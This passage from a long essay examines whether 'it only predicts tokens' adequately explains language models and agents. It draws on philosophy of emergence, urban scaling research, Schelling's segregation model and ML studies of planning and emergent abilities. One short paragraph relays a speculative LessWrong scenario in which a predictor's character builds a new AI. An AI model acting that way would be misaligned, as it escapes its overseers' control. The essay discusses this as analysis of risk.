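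Even a perfect analogy could show only that an account of how something is assembled may leave something out. Whether it does for language models depends on what they have learned. The paper's evidence is that models use many earlier tokens and the relations among them, rather than only the last token. This rules out the crudest view of prediction, but a critic's argument doesn't depend on that view.

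### Explanations that compete and explanations that don't

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments meant to debunk talk of a model's beliefs, knowledge or reasoning. (Two of the four authors work at Google, which develops such models.) Many of these arguments rest on the claim that mental states are superfluous because the model's training or mechanism already explains what it does. According to the paper, such an argument works only if accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the mental one ("Competition") and the debunking explanation is the better of the two ("Better Explanation").

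The shop agent from earlier shows why the first test is hard to pass. We can explain its repair by saying that it worked out that the code was subtracting a percentage as if it were a sum of money, or by saying that it produced a series of probable tokens. The two explanations are compatible, just as "she reached for the glass because she was thirsty" is compatible with a description of the nerve signals to her arm. A few philosophers think that brain science will replace talk of thirst and desire, so Grzankowski and colleagues give critics a choice between accepting that the same argument debunks human minds and explaining why the two levels of explanation compete in a machine but not in a person.

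Explanations that appeal to training have a similar problem. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. "Next-token prediction on broad data" describes an enormous collection of tasks, including reasoning tasks. A model may learn shortcuts for these tasks instead of learning to reason, but having trained on them is compatible with the claim that it learned to reason.

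When two explanations compete, simplicity decides between them only if they are otherwise equally good. Critics usually prefer prediction because it is simpler, but Grzankowski and colleagues think "it predicts tokens" is much less informative. Piper unintentionally gives an example when she asks how a system that can only produce the likeliest next token could write deliberately surprising text on request. A critic can correctly answer that surprising text is the likely continuation of such a request. But if the model had written something dull, the critic could have called that the likely continuation too, so the answer gives no reason to expect either outcome.

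The paper's example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes and we explain this by saying that it keeps track of what characters believe, we should expect it to pass other tests of the same ability. Saying only that it predicts tokens gives us no reason to expect either success or failure on those tests.

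A critic could object that token prediction does give us reason to expect a model to fail when someone slightly changes the story, as some models have. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this expectation comes from a narrower hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. Token prediction is compatible with both superficial matching and a general grasp of what people believe. Experiments can decide between these two hypotheses about what the model learned, but both go beyond the reductive claim.

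The paper makes one important exception, for claims about feelings. Developers train models on text in which people describe their experiences, which plausibly explains in full how a model can write "I feel anxious". Here the explanation from training does compete with the explanation that the model is conscious, because a model can produce a convincing description of pain without being in pain, whereas it can't reliably answer new sums correctly without some way of working them out. The exception therefore supports the critics who dismissed the emotional log entries in the Hugging Face case, but it doesn't give them a similar reason to dismiss the agents' ability to plan or write code.

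*Deflating Deflationism* concludes that people may ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, but only in a thin sense, where a belief is roughly an internal state that represents something and affects behaviour in the right way. It advises much more caution about consciousness.

### What shaped a system and what the system does

Some readers objected to Piper that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. Scott Alexander answered them in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, 2026), arguing that the reductive claim confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped human beings by favouring those who survived and reproduced, but someone doing a maths problem isn't necessarily thinking about reproduction, or even about how good marks could lead to a good job and then a family. Similarly,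 token prediction shaped a language model's weights, but that doesn't establish what the weights now compute. He cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks, in which researchers found an unexpected geometrical method rather than a table of likely tokens.

Erich Grunewald had made much the same point three years earlier in *Against LLM Reductionism* (Grunewald, 2023), calling language models "next-token-prediction artefacts" rather than next-token predictors. Training strengthens whatever tendencies improve predictions on the training text, but those tendencies need not be about prediction. Similarly, family affection evolved because it helped spread genes, but it is not about spreading genes. The difference becomes visible in new surroundings, as when people use contraceptives.

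Grunewald imagines 100,000 chimpanzees that live in isolation and guess the next word of texts from the internet. The best 1 per cent breed, and this continues for a trillion years. The first successful mutants would choose "the" and "a" a lot. Later ones might complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and much later ones might have habits that nobody could tell apart from knowledge and deduction. He presents this as speculation, and he does not know whether such a creature could use its abilities outside the world of text. He also concedes that the chimpanzees are a faulty metaphor for language models. The thought experiment shows that selecting for prediction could produce abilities beyond guessing words, but it can't show that training a particular network has done so.

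Alexander goes further and says that people are predictors too. He relies on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. He calls this "a very close (not exact) analogue" of token prediction. In his deliberately simplified example, a child learns to add partly because adding lets the child correctly predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

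This parallel is the weakest part of his essay. He presents predictive coding as an increasingly accepted organising principle of the brain and explains it with a definition from Wikipedia, but neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain works this way. Even if the theory is right, brains and models differ in large ways. A person's actions change what she senses next, whereas a model in pretraining reads text that other people have already finished. A brain's predictions also stay inside it, so a child can expect to hear "six" without saying anything, while a model's predictions are its output, from which the software draws the next token. People also learn from hunger, pain and praise, although post-training narrows this gap by giving models rewards.

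Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on the parallel. It needs only one clear case in which a process optimised for one thing produced something that does another, and evolution is one. He admits that the evolutionary comparison is slightly off, since evolution corresponds better to the companies that design models than to token prediction itself. But he also writes that the processes inside people and AIs both look like "good, normal thinking", and the distinction between what shaped a system and what the system does can't support that claim. Evolution also produced moths that circle lamps, so optimisation doesn't guarantee good thinking. Finding out whether training has given a model something like arithmetic or a collection of crude tricks requires examining that model.

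Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia offers a shorter argument in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (Turner, 2026). He considers "a wet bag of atoms" an accurate but useless description of a person, because it omits every pattern that makes people interesting. He draws on the physicist Philip Anderson, who, like the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Hilary Putnam, defended the independence of higher-level explanations. Turner's example is a good answer to anyone who treats the word "just" as an argument. However, a puddle is also a collection of molecules, and that description leaves out little of interest. His comparison assumes that language models are more like people than like puddles in this respect, which is what the critics dispute.

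### Any writer can be described as a next-token predictor

The universality argument uses only the chain rule of probability, with no comparison to brains or genes. Suppose Ana ends 50% of her emails with "See you soon", 30% with "See you Monday" and 20% with "Thanks". Her first token is then "See" with probability 0.8 and "Thanks" with probability 0.2. After "See" she always types "you". After "See you", the probability of "soon" is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and that of "Monday" is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Multiplying the steps for "See you Monday" gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.375 = 0.3, the original probability of that ending.

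The same method works for any source of text. The probability of each token, given the earlier ones, is

P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = P(x₁, …, xᵢ) / P(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

When these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the whole text. A program that drew tokens with these probabilities would produce Ana's endings exactly as often as she does. The calculation doesn't depend on how she chooses them, and she may well do so by looking at her calendar. The same method would work for a novelist's chapters or a mathematician's proofs, though the list of probabilities would be vastly longer.

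So a description that fits every possible source of text can't rule out the ability to produce any particular text. "It can't really do mathematics" therefore doesn't follow from "it only outputs next tokens". The fact that the description also fits Ana doesn't show that she calculates probabilities, though those who say that people are "also just next-token predictors" often assume that it does.

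The argument also shows only that the right probabilities exist, not that a network can compute them. Someone making a table might choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633 = 89 × 97". A predictor that processes the text from left to right gets 8633 first, and has to find the factors to give "89" a high probability. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the factors. Perfect prediction can therefore require more ability than the writer had, and no amount of ordinary training guarantees it.

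### What training history may prevent

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan accept the universality argument but point out that it concerns only the form of the output, so training could still fail to find the right probabilities. They tested this with a star-shaped puzzle in which several paths, each a chain of numbered points, lead out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the centre and the far end of one path, and must write out the path from the centre to that end. Working backwards from the end involves no choices, while the only difficult step in working forwards is choosing the first point.

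Training always supplies the true preceding text, so the model can predict every point after the first by looking up the link that starts at the current point, without using the path's intended endpoint. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn more only from predicting the first point. That requires a whole chain of correct backward steps, and getting only some of them right provides almost no training signal. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, the model would have to find one combination among 100,000.

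The researchers trained several networks, including a pretrained version of GPT-2, on up to 200,000 of these puzzles. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new puzzles of the same shape, scoring about 50 per cent with two paths and 20 per cent with five. When the researchers had the networks write the path from the far end back to the centre, even small ones learned to solve the puzzles, still with ordinary next-token training. The failure therefore comes from combining that training with answers whose first token depends on later ones, which is a narrower conclusion than "next-token predictors can't plan".

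Later papers support the finding. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again reports chance-level results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect scores after also training the network to predict its own next internal state. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studies a two-layer network on a tiny star puzzle and finds that predicting several tokens ahead makes the needed patterns easier to discover.

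This is compatible with *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, which proves that a good enough next-token predictor also gets longer passages right. That proof concerns a network that training has already made good at prediction. In the star puzzle, the error on the first point could still fall a long way, but training doesn't lower it further.

Earlier training can also affect how a model behaves after developers train it further. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. One task was to decode a message in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message, yet the model was right 92 per cent of the time when the answer was highly probable text and 47 per cent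 when it was very improbable. It did far better than older models on unusual tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word, though it used more tokens on them than on the ordinary versions.

McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training objective that models should do better on probable text, and experiments confirmed it, so the complaint that explanations from training predict nothing is too strong. They succeeded because they named a specific bias and predicted where it should appear. Their explanation leaves out nearly everything about the weights and describes a tendency of the whole model, so it is itself a higher-level explanation.

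None of these experiments shows what current agents can't do. The star-puzzle experiments used small networks, and o1-preview is two years old. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the first point on the path is hard partly because the model has to write it without intermediate steps, while a reasoning model can work backwards in its own text before answering. McCoy and colleagues suggest handing some work to ordinary Python code, which an agent's harness makes possible.

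### False reassurance

Several of these writers also worry that the reductive claim makes people complacent. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber remark that if everyone believed AI systems were only next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might threaten human existence. Piper calls the claim "highbrow misinformation", the philosopher Joseph Heath's term for statements that are rarely technically false but mislead educated readers. She thinks newspapers like the claim partly because it seems to offer a reason to dismiss both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings about AI acting against human interests.

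Even if the claim is true, it gives no reason to think agents are safe. *no really it predicts next tokens*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts the claim almost literally and still warns of danger. It describes the model as a predictor wearing a mask, where the mask is the character the model is currently writing. If a sufficiently capable character decides to build a new AI, the predictor will predict the tokens that build it. This scenario is speculative, but the reasoning holds for any agent whose tokens include commands that a harness carries out.

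It is less clear that the claim reassures people in practice. None of these writers offers evidence about what readers conclude from it, and critics such as Olson and Salvaggio were hardly reassured. The opposite belief is also risky, because people who think of an agent as a clever colleague may trust it with more than they should.

The worry also isn't evidence that the reductive claim is false. Piper concedes that giving up the claim doesn't settle how many jobs AI will replace or whether it will ever develop a will at odds with human interests.

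## Cities and their inhabitants: when a higher-level explanation adds something

A city consists of people, animals and plants, but a description of any one of them won't include a rush hour or a housing shortage. People who find the reductive claim unhelpful often compare agents to cities for this reason. The analogy shows that describing the parts separately leaves something out. But a reductionist can answer that a description of every inhabitant and all their interactions would include the rush hour, so defenders of the analogy have to show that describing the city adds something even to that full account.

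In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all belong to a Google research team, apply the comparison to AI agents. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" as many agents and people interact, rather than as one enormous mind. They had already used the image in Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior* when writing about Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that, by their own account, filled with spam in little more than a week.

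Their argument is mostly a forecast, but it includes a claim about explanation. They write that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever occupies them. They think an agent's role will likewise matter more than its identity. They also mention a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. These examples are suggestive, but researchers have studied other features of cities in much more detail, including how neighbourhoods become segregated and how income grows with population.

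### Mild preferences, sharp separation

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked how much separation could result from individual choices alone. He placed 35 stars and 35 zeros, each representing a person, in a random row. Everyone wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of their own kind, which means a majority of at least five to four when they count themselves.

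At the start, 26 of the 70 were dissatisfied. Taking turns from left to right, each moved to the nearest place that met the demand. These moves left eight others dissatisfied, and once they had moved too, everyone was content. The row now had six solid blocks of about 12 members each, and on average people had more than five neighbors of their own kind for every neighbor of the other kind.

Nobody's preferences required this much separation, since a row alternating between stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, as would blocks of five. The separation went further because each move changed other people's surroundings. When a star leaves a mixed area, the stars that stay lose a like neighbour, and some of them then want to leave too. The area it moves to becomes more attractive to stars and less attractive to zeros.

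Schelling repeated the exercise on a 13-by-16 board with about a third of the squares empty. In one run where everyone wanted half their neighbours to be like themselves, the share of people with no neighbours of the other kind rose from about 10 to about 40 per cent. When they wanted only about a third, the separation was slight.

All of this follows from the rules and the starting positions, and readers can check it by working through the moves with two kinds of coin. But someone has to work through them to find the blocks of 12, which aren't apparent from the rule "at least half". Philosophers call such results weakly emergent.

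It is also hard to infer from the pattern what people wanted. In another version, people didn't mind the other kind and only wanted three neighbours like themselves in the eight surrounding squares. The board ended up about as separated as when everyone had insisted on at least half. Likewise, if a group of AI agents splits into factions, the split alone doesn't show that any agent preferred its own faction.

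Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and suggested that individual choice might rank only third among the causes of segregation. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a web page of notes and readings, praises the model but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation arose in America. A model, including a simulation of AI agents, can show that simple rules are enough to produce a pattern without showing that they produced it in a particular case.

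### Do people earn more because their city is bigger?

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, looked for regularities across whole systems of cities. They described the relation between a city's population N and a total Y, such as its wages or road surface, with the formula

Y = Y₀ × N^β

Y₀ is a constant. If the exponent β is 1, doubling the population doubles the total. If β is above 1, the total more than doubles, so there is more per person. These are some of the exponents that Bettencourt and colleagues reported, with what each implies for a city twice as large:

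| Total | Exponent β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Wages, US | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | None |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 11% less |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | 15% less |

The exponent for economic output is often near 1.15, the value that *Urban Scaling and Effects of Municipal Boundaries* (2022) gives for the Netherlands. If a city of 1 million people produces 50 billion euros a year, a city of 2 million should produce about 2.22 (2^1.15) times as much, or 111 billion euros. Output per person is then about 55,500 euros instead of 50,000, an increase of 11 per cent.

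The exponent looks like a good example of a fact about cities rather than people, because no inhabitant has one. Bettencourt and colleagues attributed the exponents above 1 to social interaction, which spreads knowledge and creates wealth. Later researchers questioned both the numbers and this explanation.

Any such calculation depends on where the city's boundary is drawn. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, built cities in England and Wales out of 8,850 small districts. They joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added areas from which enough people commuted. Varying these thresholds gave them more than 20,000 maps. On every map, most totals, including income, grew roughly in proportion to population. For patents, the exponent was clearly above 1 when they included all settlements of more than 10,000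 people, but not when they raised the minimum to 50,000. They suspect that London's dominance makes the country unusual, so their results don't refute the American ones.

Whether a city total appears to grow faster than population also depends on the statistical method. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, fitted five models to 15 data sets, with different assumptions about how much cities of similar size vary. They found four totals growing faster than population, three growing more slowly, four growing in proportion and four inconclusive cases. For cinema attendance in European cities, the usual method gave an exponent of 1.46, while a model that fitted the data better gave 1.00. American economic output grew faster than population under all five models, with exponents from 1.11 to 1.14. But 12 of the 15 data sets were incompatible with every model.

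Even a reliable scaling exponent wouldn't show that city life makes people more productive, because productive people may move to big cities. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström, 2019) tested this with Swedish population records. The researchers first compared wages among 1.29 million employed Swedish-born men, allowing for education, experience, cognitive test scores and type of job. They then followed men who moved to larger labour markets. After ten years, those who moved to the Stockholm area earned about 37 per cent more than the researchers estimated they would have earned if they had stayed. Combining the two methods, the researchers attributed between 34 and 61 per cent of the wage effect to social interaction in cities and the rest to differences in who lived there.

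In *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities*, Arvidsson, Lovsjö and Keuschnigg (2023) found that a small number of residents, the most productive and best-connected, account for 36 to 80 per cent of the scaling effects that earlier researchers had reported. These residents' advantages grow with the size of the city, so the effect is still not a fact about separate individuals.

City size can also explain little about a particular city, even when the pattern across cities is real. *A universal scaling law of intra-urban inequality* covers more than 11,000 cities and reports that inequality in heat exposure rises by about 9 per cent when population doubles. Yet population accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between cities.

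### Pegs, money and pigeons

Schelling's board shows that facts about a group can be hard to predict from facts about its members. Several philosophers have made the stronger claim that a higher-level explanation can be better even for someone who knows everything about the parts.

In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), Hilary Putnam describes a board with a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A rigid cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole because its face is slightly narrower than the hole. It can't go through the round hole because the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches.

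Someone who knew the position of every atom could in principle calculate each path the peg might take and reach the same answer. Putnam thought this calculation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it hides the few relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones. It would also apply only to that peg and that board, whereas the geometric explanation applies to any rigid material. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that the atomic explanation isn't objectively worse. It gives more detail about one case, while the geometric explanation covers more cases, and which we prefer depends on what we want to know.

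Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). He used the example of Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If people must accept two coins at the same face value, they spend the one with less precious metal and keep the other. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but physics has no single category that covers payments by shell beads, banknotes and signed cheques. To restate an economic law, a physicist would need an enormous list of physical arrangements joined by "or".

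In 1992 the philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim based an objection on this variety. He asked why one law should hold for things that share a higher-level name but differ completely underneath. "Jade", for example, refers to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so what we learn from samples of one gives us no reason to expect the same of the other. The objection is a useful warning about AI agents. Two agents might both seem to "plan", one by comparing possible routes and the other by repeating a familiar sequence of steps, and a rule based on the first could fail for the second.

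In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that we could start from those laws and work out the rest of the world. In one of his examples, an ammonia molecule is a tiny pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so it doesn't stay in either form. A sugar molecule is far larger and keeps whichever of its two mirror-image forms it starts with, even though the basic laws treat both forms almost exactly alike. To explain why the sugar in living things has one form, we need its history as well as the laws. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell interpret "more is different" as replacing a highly detailed mechanism with a theory that has a few effective variables, much as Putnam's geometry replaces the atoms.

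Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) offers a way to choose how much detail to include when describing a cause. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "Scarlet" is too specific a description of the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too general, because it would have ignored blue. "Red" is what Yablo called proportional, meaning that it includes enough to bring about the effect and no unnecessary detail. The best level of description therefore depends on the effect we want to explain. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, "scarlet" would be the right description.

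### A test: swap the parts, change the outcome

Together, these arguments suggest that a higher-level explanation is worth having if it still holds when different parts take over the same roles, and if we can use it to work out what to change to alter the outcome. Putnam's explanation meets both conditions, because it holds for a steel peg as well as a wooden one, and it implies that widening the round hole would let the peg through.

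The shop agent from earlier, which corrected a discount formula after a failed test, shows why both halves are necessary. Consider three explanations of the repair:

- "The model predicted probable tokens." This survives any swap of one language model for another, including a swap for a model that would have made the wrong repair. But it doesn't tell us what to change to get a different result.
- "These particular weights had these particular values." Changing them might well change the repair, so this identifies something to alter. But it says nothing about another model that makes the same repair with different weights.
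- "The agent used the test result to find and correct the formula." We should then expect another competent model to make a similar repair in the same harness. If the test had reported the right price, we should expect the agent to leave the file alone.

Only the third explanation passes both halves, provided those expectations are correct, and they could easily be wrong. If the agent changed the formula regardless of the test result, the explanation would be false, no matter how sensible the agent's written reasoning looked.

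City size is a weaker explanation. Keuschnigg and colleagues' study of movers provides a version of the swap, since the same man earned more in a larger labour market. But if two neighbouring towns merged their councils, the population of "the city" would double on paper and nobody would earn more. To raise earnings, one would have to change something that usually comes with size, such as how easily workers find suitable jobs. The scaling exponent doesn't identify what that is, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) mentions a review that lists dozens of mechanisms that could produce such scaling.

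On Schelling's board, lowering the share of like neighbors that everyone demands from a half to a third greatly reduces separation. This changes the individuals' rules, but predicting the size of the effect requires an account of how their moves affect one another. Separation also falls when people consider a wider area, at least if their demands are moderate and the two groups are similar in size.

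The test requires specifying in advance which replacements count. Otherwise, a defender of the higher-level explanation could blame every failure on an unsuitable part. Passing the test also doesn't show that a system has a mind. "The heating came on because the room was below 18 degrees" holds whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a chip, but people don't conclude from this that the thermostat thinks.

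### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim also developed the best-known argument that higher-level causes add nothing to physical ones. He reasoned that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If the electrical activity in a computer's chips is enough to produce every character of the shop agent's repair, then the agent's working out the mistake seems to contribute nothing further. The repair might have two separate and sufficient causes, like the death of someone hit by two fatal bullets at the same moment, but it would be strange if this happened every time anyone worked something out. Otherwise, working out the mistake either is the same thing as the electrical activity or causes nothing.

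This argument would be awkward for defenders of the reductive claim, because token prediction is also a higher-level description of what the chips do. If the chips' electrical activity rules out reasoning as a cause, it rules out token prediction too. Ned Block, another philosopher of mind, raised this problem in 2003, asking whether the argument would leave causes only at the lowest level of physics, and what would follow if there were no lowest level.

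Kim's answer to this helps people who want to explain wholes. He accepted that the weight of a ten-kilogram table is a cause, since the table can crush a foot and none of its molecules can. His argument was about two properties of the same thing, such as a person's pain and the state of that person's brain. A city's street plan and an agent's arrangement of model, tools and files belong to the whole, so by Kim's own reasoning they can be causes. It is less clear that an agent's goals can be, because they might be another description of its stored text and weights.

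Yablo replies that the two causes don't compete. The triangle was red by being scarlet, so its scarlet color doesn't stop its redness from having an effect. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, reaches a similar result by defining a cause as something that makes a difference when someone changes it. By that standard, the test result in the shop example is a cause of the repair, and a tiny voltage change that leaves every token the same is not. Kim objected that a cause has to produce its effect, and that one thing can depend on another without being produced by it. Philosophers still disagree about which notion of cause is right, but an engineer who needs to know what to change can use the higher-level explanation under either.

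A reductionist can also accept higher-level explanations without treating them as additions to physics. *Seq Rerun Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, a LessWrong page, summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for this. He was answering John Keats, whose poem *Lamia* complains that "cold philosophy" will empty the air of spirits and the mines of gnomes, and unweave the rainbow. Yudkowsky replied that science explained away the spirits and gnomes because they never existed, but it only explained the rainbow, which people can still see after learning how water drops bend and reflect light to form it.

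Yudkowsky is a reductionist who holds that reality has only one level and that the different levels belong to our descriptions of it. "It's only token prediction" could explain something real, as physics explains the rainbow, or explain away something that doesn't exist, as science did with gnomes. Critics have to say which they mean. The feelings in an agent's log may be like the gnomes. An agent's use of a test result to choose its next step is more like the rainbow if changing the result reliably changes the step.

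### How agents differ from citizens

The city analogy needs many inhabitants, but the shop agent had only one model, which the harness called five times. Evans and colleagues reply that a single reasoning model contains something like a community. They cite their own study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models whose written reasoning contains perspectives that argue with and check one another. They report that encouraging this conversation made the models more accurate, which is the kind of evidence the second half of the test requires. Still, a single writer can improve an essay by imagining an opponent, so the result doesn't require separate parties inside the model.

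The agents in a large group may all be copies. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy a subtask and then combine the results. Citizens differ much more, and the Swedish research suggests that a large part of the urban wage effect comes from those differences. A company that doubles its number of identical agents therefore has no reason to expect 11 per cent more from each.

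Copies can also share mistakes. Suppose five agents vote on an answer and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent. Real copies usually fall in between, since they may receive different contexts and the software may draw different tokens. But a group of similar parts can still behave in interesting ways, as Schelling's stars and zeros did even though they all followed the same rule.

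People also write many of the rules that agents follow. If a developer tells one agent to plan and another to check, and they do so, the instructions explain the division of labour without any need to talk about an emerging society. Evans and colleagues recommend building hierarchy and structured disagreement into such systems. Cities have planners and laws too, although no one assigns most residents their friends or jobs. But people who choose the rules don't necessarily choose the result. Schelling set every rule himself, and the blocks still came out more than twice as large as the rules required.

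In one way, agents suit the test better than cities do. An engineer can change either the model or the harness while keeping the other fixed, and repeat the task a hundred times. Nobody can rerun the last 20 years in Stockholm with different residents, so Keuschnigg and colleagues had to estimate what the movers would have earned at home.

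## The demand that emergence be measured before it is claimed

Some people who accept system-level explanations still object to calling an agent's behaviour "emergent", because they think the word often stands in for an explanation. They ask anyone who uses it to provide something others can check, such as a correct prediction, a shorter description that works as well as a longer one, or a deliberate change to the system that has the expected effect.

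### Weak and strong emergence

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau called a pattern weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but people can derive it only by running the system, or a simulation of it, step by step. One of his examples is a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. The pattern keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles. The rules determine every step, but people had to run the pattern to find out that it settles.

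The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2006 that a phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce facts about it from facts about its parts, even in principle. He thought consciousness was the one clear case. His definition of weak emergence is looser than Bedau's, since it requires only that the result be unexpected given the rules. What counts as weakly emergent in his sense can change as people learn more, which gives some support to Muldowney and colleagues' remark that emergence may be in the eye of the beholder.

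An agent's behaviour is almost certainly not strongly emergent. Someone who kept the weights, the harness's code, every random draw and every tool result could repeat the calculation and get the same text, provided the chips did the arithmetic in the same order. Whether the agent is conscious is a separate question, and we can explain how the shop agent repaired the discount formula without answering it. Weak emergence is far more common. It occurs in Schelling's rows of stars and zeros, and in many programs complicated enough to surprise their programmers.

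People in this debate often argue about different claims, with one side denying the strong kind of emergence and the other asserting something much weaker. Mint objects that the agents were only running tool calls in a loop, denying that the loop contains an extra ingredient. Goedecke claims only that thinking of agents as broadly human-like helps people predict what they will do, so both could be right. People make the opposite mistake when they show that a group of agents did something nobody foresaw and conclude that the group has a mind.

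Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, instead calls a thing emergent when it depends on its parts at every moment but is distinct from them and has effects of its own. A pattern that takes 1,103 steps to work out may have no effects beyond those of its cells, so something emergent in Bedau's sense may not be emergent in hers.

### Crossing out the word

*The Futility of Emergence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) points out that the usual definition of emergence, behaviour that arises from the interaction of many simpler elements, fits everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent tells us almost nothing about it. Yudkowsky objects to offering "emergence" as the whole explanation, but accepts "emerges from" or "arises from" when a specific model follows, as in the statement that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime according to general relativity.

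Yudkowsky's test is to delete the word "emergent" from a sentence and check whether any information is lost. One example is "The agents' cooperation was an emergent result of their messages." With or without the word, a reader learns that the messages led to cooperation, but not which messages mattered or what would have prevented it. Yudkowsky compares the word to "magic", which people once used to give equally satisfying and uninformative explanations.

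When a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, Yudkowsky answered, "Yes. So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism." A label that fits a metal whether or not it superconducts can't explain superconductivity. *Is Emergence Magic?*, a later LessWrong essay that quotes his answer, fairly criticizes him for attacking loose uses of the word instead of the work of its leading defenders. Bedau's definition excludes, among other things, the area of a field made up of a thousand square plots, because anyone can work it out without a simulation.

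Another answer, *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, argues that calling something emergent does convey information. With agents it often does. Calling a division of labour among them emergent usually means that nobody assigned the roles, which people with access to the prompts and training records can check. The word then rules out assigned roles as the explanation, but it doesn't explain how the division of labour arose.

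### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

AI researchers gave "emergence" a different meaning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. In a well-known example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its explainer *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that this meaning is related to, but distinct from, the one used in the study of complex systems.

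*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many such jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p⁵, while the average number of wrong digits is 5 × (1 − p).

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
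|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays low for a while and then climbs steeply. Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but OpenAI's GPT-3 models behaved similarly. Their scores on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication jumped as the models grew when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. The researchers also examined the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92 per cent of these appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give an answer full marks or none.

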